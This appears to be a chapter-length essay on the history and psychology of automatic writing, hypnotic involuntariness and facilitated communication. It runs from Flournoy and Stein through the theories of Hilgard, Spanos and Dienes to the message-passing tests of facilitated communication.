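Researchers can often trace where the words in automatic writing came from, whatever happens in the writer's mind. Théodore Flournoy, a professor of psychology in Geneva, did this at length in *From India to the Planet Mars* (1900). His subject was Catherine-Élise Müller, a shop worker he called Hélène Smith, who took no money for her séances. He joined her circle in 1894 and observed her for about five years. In trance she lived as an Indian princess and as Marie Antoinette, and she visited Mars, where the inhabitants spoke to her in their own language. She later wrote that language in a new alphabet.

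Flournoy collected the Martian texts and her French translations, and compared them word by word. The sounds were all French, the letters corresponded to French letters, and the grammar was French too. Only the vocabulary was new. French puts its negation around the verb, as *ne ... pas*, and Martian did the same with *kié ... ani*. His best example was the question *kèvi bérimir m hed*, which meant *quand reviendra-t-il*, "when will he come back?" French speakers insert the *t* to separate two vowels. *Bérimir* ends in a consonant, so Martian needed no separator, but it had an *m* in the same place. A language that developed independently is unlikely to have a useless letter there, but someone translating from French one word at a time, and inventing a replacement for each piece, would produce one.

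Flournoy then told Smith why he doubted the language. Within weeks she was bringing messages in a new one, "Ultra-Martian", which supposedly came from a more distant planet and looked much less like French. The change is easier to explain if whatever produced the languages had heard his criticism of the first one's syntax than if they came from real planets.

In the Indian scenes, Smith named a prince, Sivrouka, who built a fortress at Tchandraguiri in 1401. The historians Flournoy consulted had never heard of him, but Flournoy eventually found the prince, the fortress and the date in de Marlès's French history of India, published in 1828. There were copies in Geneva, though Smith insisted that she had never seen the book, and Flournoy could not show when or where she had. His case is therefore circumstantial, but the match is close, and a forgotten glance at a book is a far more ordinary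 explanation than reincarnation. He coined the word "cryptomnesia" for a memory that returns without feeling like a memory.

On this account, Smith had forgotten where she had learned something. That is different from forgetting what she had just written, and it can happen to people who compose in full awareness, as some accidental plagiarists have found. Flournoy's method can identify whose knowledge determined the words, but it reveals little about what she experienced. He thought her romances came from a subliminal imagination like the one Myers described, but the useless *m* is equally consistent with a fully conscious Smith making the language up at home. He thought she was sincere mainly because he had known her for years and she had no financial motive.

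### Two students train themselves

In *Normal Motor Automatism* (1896), Leon Solomons and Gertrude Stein, later famous as an experimental writer, asked how much of a hysterical patient's "second personality" an ordinary person could imitate. They were students in the Harvard psychological laboratory, and their only subjects were each other. They planned to split the second personality into its elements, such as moving without intending to, writing down a heard word without noticing, and inventing sentences. If a healthy person could do each of these automatically, there would be no need to suppose that the patient contained another person. They declined to say whether some hidden consciousness accompanied the acts, because they thought experiment could not settle this for healthy people either.

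They started with a planchette, a glass plate on metal balls. One of them rested a hand on it and tried to get absorbed in a novel while the other nudged the plate. The arm did not start by itself, but once moving it tended to keep going, and the reader often could not tell whether the arm or the experimenter was causing the movement. Even when readers learned to tell the difference, both kinds of movement felt "extra personal", as if neither had anything to do with them. Next they scribbled continuously while reading and found that short words from the page, such as "the" and "in", slipped into the scribble.

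Taking dictation while reading was much harder. At first the reader saw the words of the story without following it. After a few hours of practice the reader could comfortably read while writing down a word every fifteen or twenty seconds, but only by switching rapidly between the two tasks. With more training, for which they gave no total, the experience changed in a regular order. The feeling of effort disappeared first. Then the impulse to move disappeared, so that the reader heard the word and knew what the hand had written but did not feel that he or she had written it. Occasionally the reader also stopped being aware of the heard word and the sensations from the arm, for five or six words at a time. Awareness always returned because the reader noticed the hand moving, never because of the voice.

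They also read aloud from a dull book while listening to an exciting one. They wrote that a reader who "does not go insane during the first few trials" can read whole pages aloud without noticing. When readers suddenly heard their own voice again, they took it for someone else's.

When Solomons and Stein let their hands write spontaneously, they often knew which word was coming and watched with idle curiosity to see whether it would. The word came, but it still did not feel like theirs. They concluded that to feel like the author, a writer must feel the impulse to move as well as know what is coming. This fits the comparator account only if the prediction that counts is the one the brain derives from its own command to the muscles. It is harder to reconcile with retrospective inference, on which having the matching thought beforehand should have made the word feel like theirs.

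Solomons and Stein tried to distinguish unconsciousness from forgetting. For most of the time after training, they felt certain that they had been aware of each word as they wrote it, yet they could not recall a single one, even if the experimenter had dictated the same sentence over and over. They thought the complete blanks were cases of real unconsciousness, because these came on suddenly and did not grow out of this kind of forgetting. But the distinction depends entirely on their memories of their own experience, and forgetting might also come on suddenly. They also wanted the experiment to work. When June Downey and John Anderson tried something similar at the University of Wyoming in 1915, they remained aware of their writing throughout, as Hirst, Neisser and Spelke (1978) pointed out in the magazine *Human Nature*. Stein eventually withdrew her own testimony. In *Everybody's Autobiography*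 (1937), she wrote that she and Solomons had always known what they were doing, because the laboratory had trained them to watch themselves.

Composing was the least impressive part of Solomons and Stein's automatic writing. Their hands produced grammatical phrases with little connected thought behind them, such as "This long time when he did this best time", and one phrase might recur for days. Awareness returned every six or seven words, so they could not rule out that even the occasional bit of sense came from those moments. These results fall far short of Lucie's sum, let alone Cummins's Cleophas scripts. Solomons and Stein replied that an intelligent script might draw on habits nobody knew the patient had, or on brief moments of ordinary awareness. Either explanation may be true of a particular case, but if both are always allowed, no script, however clever, could count as evidence against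 them.

### Stein's ninety-one volunteers

Two ambitious students were a poor sample, and Stein went on to test 41 men and 50 women from Harvard and Radcliffe. In *Cultivated Motor Automatism* (1898), she described a board, hung from a high ceiling, that supported the forearm and left the hand free to hold a pencil. While the volunteers kept their eyes closed and talked or daydreamed, Stein guided the board into a circle, a figure of eight or a row of *m* shapes, then let go, repeating this until the arm carried on alone. She sometimes rested her hand on the edge so that volunteers could not tell who was moving the board. Only five men and four women gave no automatic response in two sittings. She thought New Englanders usually needed an extra sitting because they were afraid of letting themselves go.

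So about nine in ten healthy students could do something of the kind, which counts against the view that automatism is a symptom, though they mostly drew loops. Stein sorted the best performers into excitable people, who needed distraction, and sluggish, suggestible people, who did best when quiet and drowsy. She thought the second group was closer to hysterics. These were her own impressions, with no independent judge. She also knew what she was looking for and used admittedly deceptive hints to get people started.

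Her most useful observations concern volunteers who were wrong about their own writing. She asked one man to think of a word. Afterwards he thought he might have written "cat" but was sure he had not written "rat", the word his thoughts had moved to. He had clearly written "rat". Another man drew the same meaningless curves again and again, convinced that he was writing a word. Forgetting does not explain the second man's mistake, because he was still writing when he made it. It seems that these people's beliefs about the writing came from what they had been thinking, and that signals from the hand did little to correct them.

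### An accusation and a method

In *Has Gertrude Stein a Secret?* (1934), the psychologist B. F. Skinner used the Harvard papers that Stein had co-written to argue that much of her book *Tender Buttons* (1914) was automatic writing. He quoted her description of the 1896 specimens as words that fit together without connected thought, and said that any ordinary reader would describe the book the same way. He added that she wrote on scraps of paper, worked well amid noise, liked writing the letter *m*, and had handwriting that her companion Alice Toklas could often read more easily than she could. *The Autobiography of Alice B. Toklas*, which Stein had already written in Toklas's voice, claimed that Stein never had subconscious reactions and was not a successful subject for automatic writing. Skinner accepted that she was sincere but concluded that she had forgotten.

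The similarity of style is real, but a writer who had spent months producing such sentences could also write them on purpose. Skinner also made his theory too easy to defend. He attributed the intelligible passages to "flashes of consciousness", which left only the unintelligible ones as evidence about the automatic author, and he then found that this author had nothing to say. He noticed the circularity and tried to avoid it by arguing that the remaining passages also match the laboratory specimens, but that argument still rests on style. None of his evidence helps determine whether Stein was unaware of writing these sentences, was unaware of what they meant, or had forgotten how she wrote them. According to *Ökonomie der Aufmerksamkeit*, a German essay on the experiments, only a few scholars read her work as automatic writing.

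The Surrealists deliberately sought the state that Skinner thought Stein had entered by accident. In 1919 André Breton, who had worked with psychiatric patients as a medical student, and Philippe Soupault wrote as fast as they could, with no subject in mind and without stopping to judge the results, which they published as *Les Champs magnétiques*. Breton claimed in his *Manifesto of Surrealism* (1924) that they had some fifty pages by the end of the first day, and he defined Surrealism as a way of expressing thought without any control by reason. He and Soupault used the mediums' method without the spirits. They knew that they were writing and could read the words as they appeared, so their writing was not unconscious. They gave up deciding what to say, as far as anyone can, but signed the book. The answers to the four questions therefore differ less for the Surrealists than for a medium,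 because the Surrealists disowned control of the words but never said that anybody else had written them.

### Reading and writing at once

Spelke, Hirst and Neisser (1976), in *Skills of divided attention*, reported the timing experiment that the nineteenth century lacked. They set out to repeat Solomons and Stein's work without relying on introspection. They paid two Cornell students, Diane and John, to read short stories silently while writing down unrelated words dictated at roughly ten a minute. The students did this for an hour a day, five days a week, over about seventeen weeks. After the stories, they answered questions about the plot and characters. Before training, Diane read about 350 words a minute and John about 480.

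At first both students read much more slowly and their handwriting deteriorated badly. By the fourth week their writing looked normal, and by the sixth their reading speeds were close to normal. In six days of controlled tests, Diane read an average of 331 words a minute while taking dictation and 329 without it, and John averaged 477 and 491. John's comprehension was lower with dictation, at 86 per cent against 96, but in a more demanding test some weeks later neither student remembered noticeably less of a story after reading it while taking dictation. An observer who had watched them as Janet watched Lucie might well have concluded that a second mind was doing the writing.

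To check what the students were taking in, the researchers hid runs of twenty related words in the lists without warning, such as twenty vehicles or a series of short sentences. Diane and John noticed none of these for four days. Later they could hardly believe that they had written down "trolley, skates, truck, horse, airplane" and fifteen more without seeing what the words had in common. Two people who took down the same kinds of list without reading at the same time spotted the pattern at once. When the hidden words rhymed, however, both students noticed on the first trial. So they were processing the sound of the words but little of their meaning.

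Calling this writing unconscious would overstate the evidence. In recognition tests, Diane picked out about three quarters of the words she had been copying, but also wrongly claimed a third of the words that had not been dictated. John picked out 70 per cent and wrongly claimed 12 per cent. They remembered some of the individual words but missed the connections between them, which suggests that the writing was unattended. However, the researchers asked about patterns only after each story, so a student might have noticed a run of vehicles and then forgotten it. Diane and John's own accounts did not settle the matter, because they sometimes remembered thinking clearly about each word and at other times said they had been unaware even of writing.

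Once the researchers told them that patterns might occur and asked them to interrupt when they noticed one, the two students caught all the rhymes and nearly all the categories. They also recognised most of the sentences. Their reading slowed at first and then recovered. In the last phase they wrote down the category of each dictated word instead of the word itself, such as "furniture" for "sofa", and with practice they did this at their normal reading speed. Unlike Lucie, Diane and John could stop and say aloud what they had noticed in the dictation, so a single person had access to both the story and the words. Janet might have replied that healthy people keep the two together and that Lucie's illness prevented this. But Lucie's ease in talking while writing had seemed to require a second mind, and two ordinary students had learned a similar skill through practice.

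One objection is that the students were switching very fast between the tasks, writing during stretches of the story that a reader can guess. To test this, Hirst, Spelke and colleagues (1980), in *Dividing Attention Without Alternation or Automaticity*, trained four more students on short stories and then gave them encyclopedia articles, where the next word is harder to guess. Three carried on as before, and one slowed down a good deal. Switching at some undetectable rate would still fit the results, but the researchers regarded that idea as untestable.

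They also dictated whole sentences, which most people could not learn to copy while reading. Two new students failed after 21 weeks, and a student who had already mastered single words gave up after 17. Mary, who had also mastered single words, needed 14 weeks to copy three-word sentences while reading normally. Arlene, a newcomer, needed two. Both understood what they copied. After writing that an active volcano was nearby and that it had begun to rumble, they tended to believe that they had also copied "The volcano began to rumble", which nobody had dictated. Hirst, Neisser and Spelke concluded that if writing like this counts as automatic, there is no apparent limit to how complex an automatic act can be. That removes one of the old reasons for believing in a second mind, which was that automatic acts had to be simple. But the experimenters supplied every word, so Mary and Arlene had to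 understand and spell the sentences without ever having to think of anything to write.

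## Hypnosis and the feeling that an act happens by itself, 1973 to 2026

Diane and John needed weeks of practice before they could write words down without attending to them, but a hypnotist can make an act feel involuntary within a minute or two by talking. He tells someone that her arm is growing lighter and starting to float. The arm rises, and afterwards she says that it went up by itself. Polito and Arbige (2024), in *Hypnotic involuntariness and the classic suggestion effect*, trace the name of this effect to the psychologist André Weitzenhoffer, who in 1974 treated the loss of the sense of agency as the defining feature of a genuine response to hypnosis. Anyone can raise an arm on request, so the main question is why she says that she didn't do it.

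People differ a good deal in how strongly they respond to suggestions, and the differences are fairly stable. Researchers measure them by giving a standard series of suggestions, and they call the people at the top of the scale highly hypnotisable. Some researchers think the induction that opens a session, with its instructions to relax and concentrate, increases responses by only about a tenth, and that even this comes from the word "hypnosis". John Kihlstrom, an American psychologist, argued for a larger effect in an interview with Cosmic Pancakes. He cited data in which people's responsiveness with and without an induction correlated at 0.79, yet the induction raised the average by 0.8 of a standard deviation, which is a large effect. Both figures can be right because an induction could make everybody more responsive while leaving their ranking much the same. Suggestions can also make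 acts feel involuntary without an induction, which is important for understanding séances, where nobody hypnotises the sitters.

### Feeling involuntary and being automatic

A person who says that her arm rose by itself is describing how the movement felt. An act could feel involuntary without being automatic in the psychological sense. Psychologists call a process automatic, roughly, if a stimulus triggers it regardless of what the person wants, it is hard to stop, and it takes little attention or effort. The usual example is reading a familiar word.

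Most tests suggest that hypnotic responses are not automatic. In a 1990 review, Steven Jay Lynn and colleagues argued, in Polito and Arbige's summary, that no specific stimulus inevitably evokes these responses and that they seem to use mental resources. In an earlier experiment, Lynn's group had asked hypnotised people to resist the suggestions. Those told that good subjects can resist were better at resisting than those told that good subjects can't, which would not happen if the responses were reflexes.

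In 1975, Ernest Hilgard's laboratory at Stanford studied attention by having people name colours aloud while one hand pressed keys in a pattern. Sometimes they pressed the keys deliberately, and sometimes under a suggestion that the hand would do it outside their awareness. The pressing interfered with the naming more under suggestion, though it should have interfered less if the hand had been working on its own. The interference probably increased because participants had to do both tasks and also keep one of them out of awareness. Janet had listened for the same kind of interference when he asked Lucie to multiply, and the result counts against his idea that the two activities run independently.

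Polito and Arbige also cite evidence on the other side. A 1998 study found that some people can respond to suggestions with little intentional control. In 2018, Polito's group used a hypnotic version of a quiz task called Clever Hands and reported that particular suggestions made people hold back correct answers they would normally give almost automatically. This shows that a suggestion can disrupt an automatic process, but the response to the suggestion may not itself be automatic, because people might hold answers back by an effortful strategy they aren't aware of using.

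### Hilgard's hidden observer

Hilgard came upon the hidden observer during a classroom demonstration. He had hypnotically suggested deafness to a blind student, who stopped reacting to loud noises and questions. Somebody wondered whether part of the student could still hear. Hilgard quietly told the student that his finger would rise if part of him could. The finger rose, and the student asked for his hearing back so he could find out what had happened. He had felt the finger lift, and it did not feel like an ordinary twitch.

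Hilgard then turned to pain, which people could rate in numbers. In the cold pressor test, a person holds a hand and forearm in ice water and repeatedly rates the pain, with 0 meaning no pain and 10 meaning enough to want to take the arm out. Hilgard's 1973 paper described a young woman who found this very painful in her normal state. When he hypnotized her and suggested that she would feel nothing, her spoken ratings stayed at 0. Meanwhile her other hand, which she could not see, gave ratings by automatic writing that rose to about the same level as her ratings without hypnosis.

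Hilgard's group later used key presses and speech as well as writing, as in a paper reprinted as *Pain and Dissociation in the Cold Pressor Test* (2006). For spoken answers, the hypnotist told the subject that when he put a hand on her shoulder, a part of her that knew everything about the experience would answer. A Macmillan psychology textbook illustrates the key-press version with a woman who shows no pain while her arm is in an ice bath but presses a key when asked whether some part of her feels pain. Even among highly hypnotisable people, only about half gave hidden reports of more pain, so the phenomenon was rare in the general population.

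Hilgard built his neodissociation theory on these reports. He thought that the mind contains many subordinate systems for moving, perceiving and remembering, under a central executive that plans and monitors what they do. Hypnosis and Suggestion's *Scientific Theories of Hypnosis* quotes him as writing that in hypnosis "the hypnotist may influence the executive function themselves" and rearrange the systems below. A barrier resembling amnesia then separates part of the executive from the part that talks to the hypnotist. The part behind the barrier still registers the pain or directs the arm, so the part that talks can sincerely deny feeling the pain or moving the arm. He called the theory "neo" because it revived Janet's idea of dissociation but dropped Janet's claim that the separated activities don't disturb each other. He also warned that the hidden observer was a metaphor for information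 the person couldn't reach, not a second personality.

### Changing the instructions

Hilgard had told his subjects that the hidden part knew more than they did. The Canadian psychologist Nicholas Spanos suspected that this instruction produced the result. In 1980 he and Erin Hewitt gave some highly hypnotisable people the usual instruction and told others that their hidden part would be less aware of what was happening in the body. The hidden part reported more pain than the person had reported aloud in the first group, and less in the second. Spanos's group later gave instructions that did not suggest whether the hidden part would report more or less pain, and the hidden and open ratings were much the same. Spanos concluded that his subjects were working out what a hidden part ought to say and reporting accordingly. He believed that people who take up the role of a hypnotised person can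 come to interpret their own experience in its terms, so he did not think his subjects were lying.

If the rating rises or falls with the instruction, an experimenter can't use it to find out how much the ice water hurts. It is less clear that this refutes the theory. Kihlstrom and Barnier (2005), in *The hidden observer*, defended Hilgard against a later experiment by Green and colleagues, who had compared hypnotised people with others told to fake hypnosis. Kihlstrom and Barnier objected that Green's group had not screened its subjects properly, and that the hypnotised people and the fakers had responded very differently to the instruction that the hidden part was less aware. Their main argument was that suggestions work through their wording and how people understand it, so the hidden observer would be sensitive to wording even if it did reflect a divided consciousness.

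If that is right, sensitivity to wording fits both explanations. But the hidden reports had seemed to support a divided mind because they revealed pain that the person was denying, and they can't support it if they also reveal whatever the instructions imply. A better test would look for something in the reports that the instructions did not supply. For instance, an experimenter could secretly change the temperature of the water and see whether the hidden ratings followed it while the spoken ratings stayed at 0. A positive result would show that the brain was still registering the cold and that the person could report it. Whether she felt the cold in the meantime would remain uncertain, because she might have worked out the rating only when the hypnotist asked for it.

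### Expectation and role

Spanos was one of several psychologists who explained hypnosis by ordinary social and mental processes. Theodore Sarbin and William Coe compared the hypnotised person to an actor so absorbed in a part that he forgets he is acting. Theodore Barber thought people respond by imagining along with the suggestion, if they have the right attitudes and motives. Irving Kirsch thought expectation mattered most, so that people who expect their arm to rise by itself feel that it does. He and Lynn later argued that all behaviour is automatic and that the feeling of having intended it is added afterwards. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* explains that, on this view, it is no stranger for a hypnotised person to be unaware of her own strategies than for someone to solve a mathematical puzzle without knowing how.

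These theories are incomplete, because someone who imagines a balloon tied to her wrist while waiting for a bus will not usually find her arm rising. Sheldrake and Dienes argue in *Can Imagining Actions as Occurring Involuntarily Cause Intentional Behaviour to Feel Involuntary?* that Barber never explained how attitudes and motives turn ordinary imagining into something that feels automatic. They also object that calling all behaviour automatic ignores the difference between following a habit and doing something that requires control. Graham Wagstaff proposed that people distract themselves from the fact that they are performing the act. But the distraction should fail when someone asks them about it, and they still insist under long questioning that the act was involuntary.

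The evidence that expectation makes people more responsive to suggestion is mixed. Wickless and Kirsch suggested to people that the room was turning red while a concealed lamp tinted it slightly red, so the people seemed to be having a vivid hallucination. Afterwards, 73 per cent of them scored as highly responsive to other suggestions, and none scored low. In 1998, Benham and colleagues used similar tricks, which raised people's expectations but not their responses.

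Spanos also tried to teach people to respond to hypnotic suggestions. In a 75-minute course he developed with Donald Gorassini, trainers corrected people's fears about hypnosis, told them to make the suggested movements happen instead of waiting for them, and encouraged them to treat the suggested story as true. Reviews of the course found that about half of the poor responders became good ones. Bates and colleagues, however, got 27 per cent to the high level, and four months later none of them was still there, though almost half were in the middle range. When Bates told trainees to be honest, their gains shrank. He took this as a sign that people had been obliging the experimenter, but the instruction might also have implied that any gain was a lie.

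In 1996 Spanos's group answered this objection by telling some people to fake their way through the course and then secretly watching each group when its members thought they were alone. The fakers stopped responding, but the trained people carried on, as did people who had been highly responsive all along. This is good evidence that they were not just performing for the experimenter. It doesn't show that their movements felt involuntary, which an observer can't see.

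### Cold control

Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner proposed cold control theory in 2007. They relied on the philosopher David Rosenthal's view that a mental state is conscious only if the person also has a thought about being in it. Rosenthal called this thought a higher-order thought, or HOT. "Cold" control is deliberate control without an accurate HOT about the intention behind it.

Suppose a hypnotist suggests that a mosquito is buzzing nearby, and someone responds by intentionally imagining one. Normally she would also think "I am imagining this", and the buzzing would seem imaginary. If she instead falsely thinks that she isn't imagining anything, the buzzing will seem to come from outside. Similarly, when she raises her arm, she intends to raise it but wrongly thinks that she doesn't. According to the theory, the only thing that changes is what she believes about her own intention.

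Hilgard thought that awareness of the act remained in a part of the mind behind a barrier. Cold control theory needs no such part, because an intention can guide a movement without anybody being conscious of it. Dienes and Perner agree with Spanos that hypnotised people act deliberately to achieve what the suggestion describes, and that expectation may encourage them to form the false thought. But they explain more specifically why the act feels involuntary. Their view also differs from dissociated control theory, which Erik Woody and Kenneth Bowers put forward in the 1990s. In that theory, the suggestion triggers the movement without involving the executive. *Brain Functional Correlates of Resting Hypnosis and Hypnotizability*, a 2024 review, describes dissociated control and cold control as the models researchers most often use to explain experimental results.

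| Theory | Does the person intend the act? | Why it feels involuntary |
|---|---|---|
| Neodissociation (Hilgard) | Yes, in a part of the executive that she can't report on | A barrier resembling amnesia separates that part from the part that speaks |
| Dissociated control (Woody and Bowers) | No, the suggestion triggers it | It is close to being involuntary |
| Role and expectation (Spanos, Kirsch) | Spanos: yes. Kirsch and Lynn: no act is really intentional | She interprets it as the situation leads her to expect |
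| Cold control (Dienes and Perner) | Yes | She has a false thought about her own intention |

According to cold control theory, suggestion changes only what people believe about their intentions, so whatever they do under suggestion they should also be able to do on purpose. The hardest case for the theory is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that names a different colour, and reading the word slows them down. If an experimenter suggests to highly hypnotisable people that the words will look like meaningless symbols, this interference falls sharply. *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference* (2022) tested ways of reducing it deliberately. Looking away from the word and blurring one's vision both reduced the interference a great deal, but neither made people name mismatched colours faster, which the suggestion does. People therefore have some voluntary control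 over the interference, but how highly hypnotisable people reduce it is still unknown. If nobody could match them by trying, that would count against the theory.

If hypnotised people intend their acts, those acts should take as much effort as deliberate ones, and the key-pressing experiment fits this prediction. Dissociated control theory has more difficulty explaining why the pressing interfered more.

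The theory also implies that highly hypnotisable people should be worse at noticing their own intentions. Researchers tested this by having people watch a fast clock, press a button whenever they liked, and report where the hand was when they first felt the intention to press. Highly hypnotisable people reported later times than others, and experienced meditators, who practise attending to their own minds, reported earlier ones. Attempts to produce the effect directly, by disrupting the front of the brain with magnetic pulses, have been less convincing. Dienes found that this increased responses to suggestion, but attempts to replicate the finding have given conflicting results or been criticised for their methods.

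One finding relies on people's time estimates instead of their reports of what they intended. People judge the gap between a voluntary key press and a tone it causes to be shorter than it is, an effect known as intentional binding. *Post hypnotically induced changes in the temporal binding of intentional action outcomes* reports that the effect was weaker when a suggestion made the press feel involuntary. Participants are unlikely to have produced this result to please the experimenter, since few would know which way their estimates should shift. But researchers still disagree about what causes binding, so it is not a direct measure of the sense of agency.

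If cold control is right about automatic writing, Cummins intended to write the Cleophas scripts, and her only mistake was believing that she hadn't intended to. This would answer two of the four questions, since she would have composed the words deliberately and her denial would be a sincere error. Cold control also conflicts with Anscombe's test, under which a writer who has to read the script to find out what she wrote did not write it intentionally. Dienes and Perner call an act intentional if an intention controls it, whether or not the person knows about the intention. Cold control was developed to explain responses such as a raised arm or an imaginary mosquito, and it may not extend to an hour of prose, in which the writer would have to keep forming new intentions and be wrong about nearly all of them.

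### Imagining that an act is involuntary

If the feeling of involuntariness comes from a false thought about one's own intention, perhaps people can learn to have that thought. Sheldrake and Dienes tried to teach it to psychology students at the University of Sussex in a pilot study that never mentioned hypnosis. They assigned 27 students to training and 27 to a control group. Both groups practised three suggestions in individual video calls: that a hand was sinking, that the two hands were moving together, and that the hands were stuck. The control group heard the suggestions and tried to imagine them. The trained group made each movement on purpose while imagining that it was happening by itself. If a student noticed a thought or sensation that reminded her she was doing it, the experimenter asked her to imagine not being aware of it, and she could try up to five times. All the students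 then listened to a recording of six other suggestions and rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they felt each effect and how involuntary it seemed.

The result was inconclusive. The trained students' average rating for involuntariness was 2.77, against 2.47 for the control group. Sheldrake and Dienes calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit the predicted effect with how well they fit no effect. It was 1.87, and they had decided to treat anything between a third and 3 as inconclusive.

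Sheldrake and Dienes then noticed that training had covered only movements, whereas three of the six test suggestions were for hallucinations of a mosquito, a taste and some music. Without those three, the trained students averaged 3.58 and the control group 2.84, and the Bayes factor rose to about 25. These averages imply that the two groups rated the hallucinations about equally involuntary, at roughly 2.0 for the trained students and 2.1 for the control group. Sheldrake and Dienes thought that students knew how to make an arm rise but not how to hallucinate a mosquito. This is plausible, but they had not planned the analysis and it left out half the test, so the result needs repeating.

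The pilot also had a more basic weakness, which Zoltan Kekecs pointed out in his review of the plan for a larger study. The review was published with the editorial decision on that plan, *Can the sense of agency and reality be altered by our meta-cognitive models?* (Zahedi, 2024). The trained students had more attempts than the control group, and an experimenter had told them that the aim was to make the movement feel involuntary. Either the extra practice or knowing what to report could have raised their ratings. Kekecs thought that the larger study, as first proposed, would test a training method based on the theory rather than the theory itself. An expectancy theorist could accept a positive result, since the training also leads people to expect that the movement will feel involuntary.

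Sheldrake and Dienes changed the design in response. They planned to let the control group practise each suggestion as often as the trained group, to replace the live experimenter almost entirely with recordings, and to exclude the most responsive tenth of students, who had little room to improve. The first experiment would test movements only, and a second would test hallucinations if the first succeeded. Zahedi accepted the plan on 31 May 2024, before they had collected any data for it. They do not appear to have published results from either experiment, so the evidence for the training is still a pilot whose planned test was inconclusive. The training is also based on the assumption that imagination helps people respond to suggestions, and *Investigating relationships between trait visual imagery and phenomenological control* (2024) describes the evidence linking vivid imagery to hypnotic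 responses as mixed.

### Suggestion without a hypnotist

Dienes, Lush and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenological control as cold control*, treat responsiveness to hypnosis as one use of people's wider ability to change how things seem to them to suit their goals, without realising that they are doing it. This could apply to a séance, where everyone hopes that the table will move by itself and would be disappointed to feel themselves pushing it. It would also explain why some sitters feel the effect much more strongly than others at the same table.

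Blakemore's robot had made people's own touch more ticklish by delaying it. *Modulating Agency in Hypnosis* reports three experiments that tried to produce a similar effect with verbal suggestions, modelled on clinical problems in monitoring one's own actions. The suggestions made people's actions feel more involuntary, particularly if the people were highly hypnotisable or had been through an induction. A wish to please the experimenter could not explain all of the effect. Retrospective inference would predict this result. A defender of the comparator account would have to say that the suggestions altered the brain's prediction, or how much weight the brain gave to the result of the comparison.

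Compliance is still the obvious worry in this research, because nearly all the evidence comes from participants' reports. *Hypnotic suggestion versus sensory modulation of bodily awareness*, a 2023 study, found no correlation between the effect of suggestion and people's desire to make a good impression, though it could not rule out subtler influences from the experiment itself. Dienes's idea makes those influences harder to deal with. A participant who guesses what an experimenter hopes to find may then have the experience and report it truthfully, so asking participants to be honest would not solve the problem. *How participants create illusory experiences to help experimenters* examined how far this happens in four studies with 2,042 people. Earlier work had linked responsiveness to suggestion with the strength of some effects in ordinary psychology experiments.

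## Facilitated communication and the tests of who is writing, 1977 to 2026

Like a hypnotised woman who says that her arm rose by itself, a facilitator can produce a movement without knowing it, but the facilitator credits it to another person, who may have no other way of correcting the mistake. Facilitated communication began in Australia in 1977, when the teacher Rosemary Crossley started supporting the arms of teenagers with cerebral palsy while they pointed to pictures and letters. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, a case report with a short history of the method, describes an early case in which a girl with cerebral palsy and severe intellectual disability typed with support that she wanted to leave her institution and go to school, and a court allowed her to.

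Crossley later worked at a centre for people with severe communication disorders. She and her colleagues found that over 70 per cent of the people there had been diagnosed with intellectual disability and that 90 per cent had difficulty using their hands, which made sign language and ordinary communication devices hard to use. She admitted that she had started without any theory. Supporters of the method came to explain it by proposing that many people who cannot speak have intact language but cannot show it because they have trouble planning and controlling movement.

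Heyworth, Chan and Lawson (2022) write in *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* that the facilitator is supposed to hold back impulsive typing and help the person start moving, as well as steady the arm. Crossley expected facilitators to withdraw their support as the person's typing improved.

The premise is reasonable for some people. Cerebral palsy can prevent speech without affecting understanding, and *Facilitated spelling* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2026) cites a study suggesting that a quarter of nonspeaking autistic people understand more language than they can express. But people who understand speech cannot necessarily compose and spell sentences, and even someone who can may not have written a particular message.

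Douglas Biklen of Syracuse University introduced the method to the United States around 1990. That year Howard Shane, who had founded a clinic at Boston Children's Hospital for people with little or no speech, heard Crossley lecture in Stockholm. He was sceptical, but he told MS NOW that he had asked himself, "What harm can it do?"

### One picture each

In a message-passing test, the researcher gives the typist and the facilitator different information. Suppose an autistic woman sits at a keyboard while a facilitator supports her wrist. A screen keeps each of them from seeing the other's picture. The woman sees a key, the facilitator sees a cup, and the researcher asks the woman to type the name of her picture.

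If the typed word is "key", it came from the woman, because the facilitator did not know about the key. If it is "cup", it came from the facilitator, because the woman did not see a cup. A jumble of letters or an unrelated word such as "tree" shows very little, because the woman may not know how to spell "key", she may be too anxious to answer, or the facilitator may be guessing.

Researchers can add trials in which both people see the same picture. Correct answers in these trials show that the pair can cope with the room, the screen and the task, though not which of them is answering. If the pair name the shared pictures and fail only when the pictures differ, stress is a poor explanation of the failure. In other trials, the person who usually receives support types without it, to show what they can do alone.

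A pass is much easier to interpret than a failure. A person is very unlikely to name several pictures hidden from the facilitator by luck, so anyone who did so reliably would show that the method worked for them. A failure has several possible explanations unless the typed word matches what the facilitator was shown.

### Twelve typists in Schenectady

Staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, took up facilitated communication in 1991 and were soon using it with 25 autistic people. Douglas Wheeler and three colleagues then tested it, fully expecting to find some objective evidence that the messages were valid. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a website opposed to the method, describes how they ran the test.

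The researchers chose the 12 people who seemed to type best. Nine reportedly typed full sentences or held long conversations with a facilitator's help. The nine facilitators believed firmly in the method. They told the participants that the study would show others that the typed words were really theirs, and asked, through facilitation, whether they would take part. All 12 typed that they would. The researchers also got permission from parents, guardians or a committee, in case the typed consent was not the participants' own.

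The researchers used pictures of familiar objects, kept the sessions short and gave participants breaks when they seemed agitated. In some trials only the participant saw a picture, and in others the facilitator also saw one, either the same or different. Participants also tried to type without physical support. Professionals at the centre who were unfamiliar with the method judged the answers. In 180 trials they found no clear case of a participant naming a picture that the facilitator had not seen. When the two pictures differed, the only correct names were for the facilitator's picture, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*.

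Supporters have replied that autistic people often have trouble finding words, particularly under pressure. That could explain a blank or garbled answer, but not why a participant who had not seen a cup typed "cup". The participants typed a lot during the test, and some typed spontaneous messages between tasks. The study was small and limited to one institution, but the researchers had picked the people with whom the method appeared to work best.

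Eberlin and colleagues, whose abstract SUNY Cortland also reprints, tested 21 autistic people before and after 20 hours of training in facilitated communication. The facilitators could not see or hear the questions. Some had reported new abilities during the training, but nobody showed unexpected literacy in the tests. *How one communication tool may fail some autistic people* (Borrell, 2020) reports the same result from 19 studies in the 1990s. Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues reviewed later work in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence* and found no new evidence that the disabled people were writing the messages.

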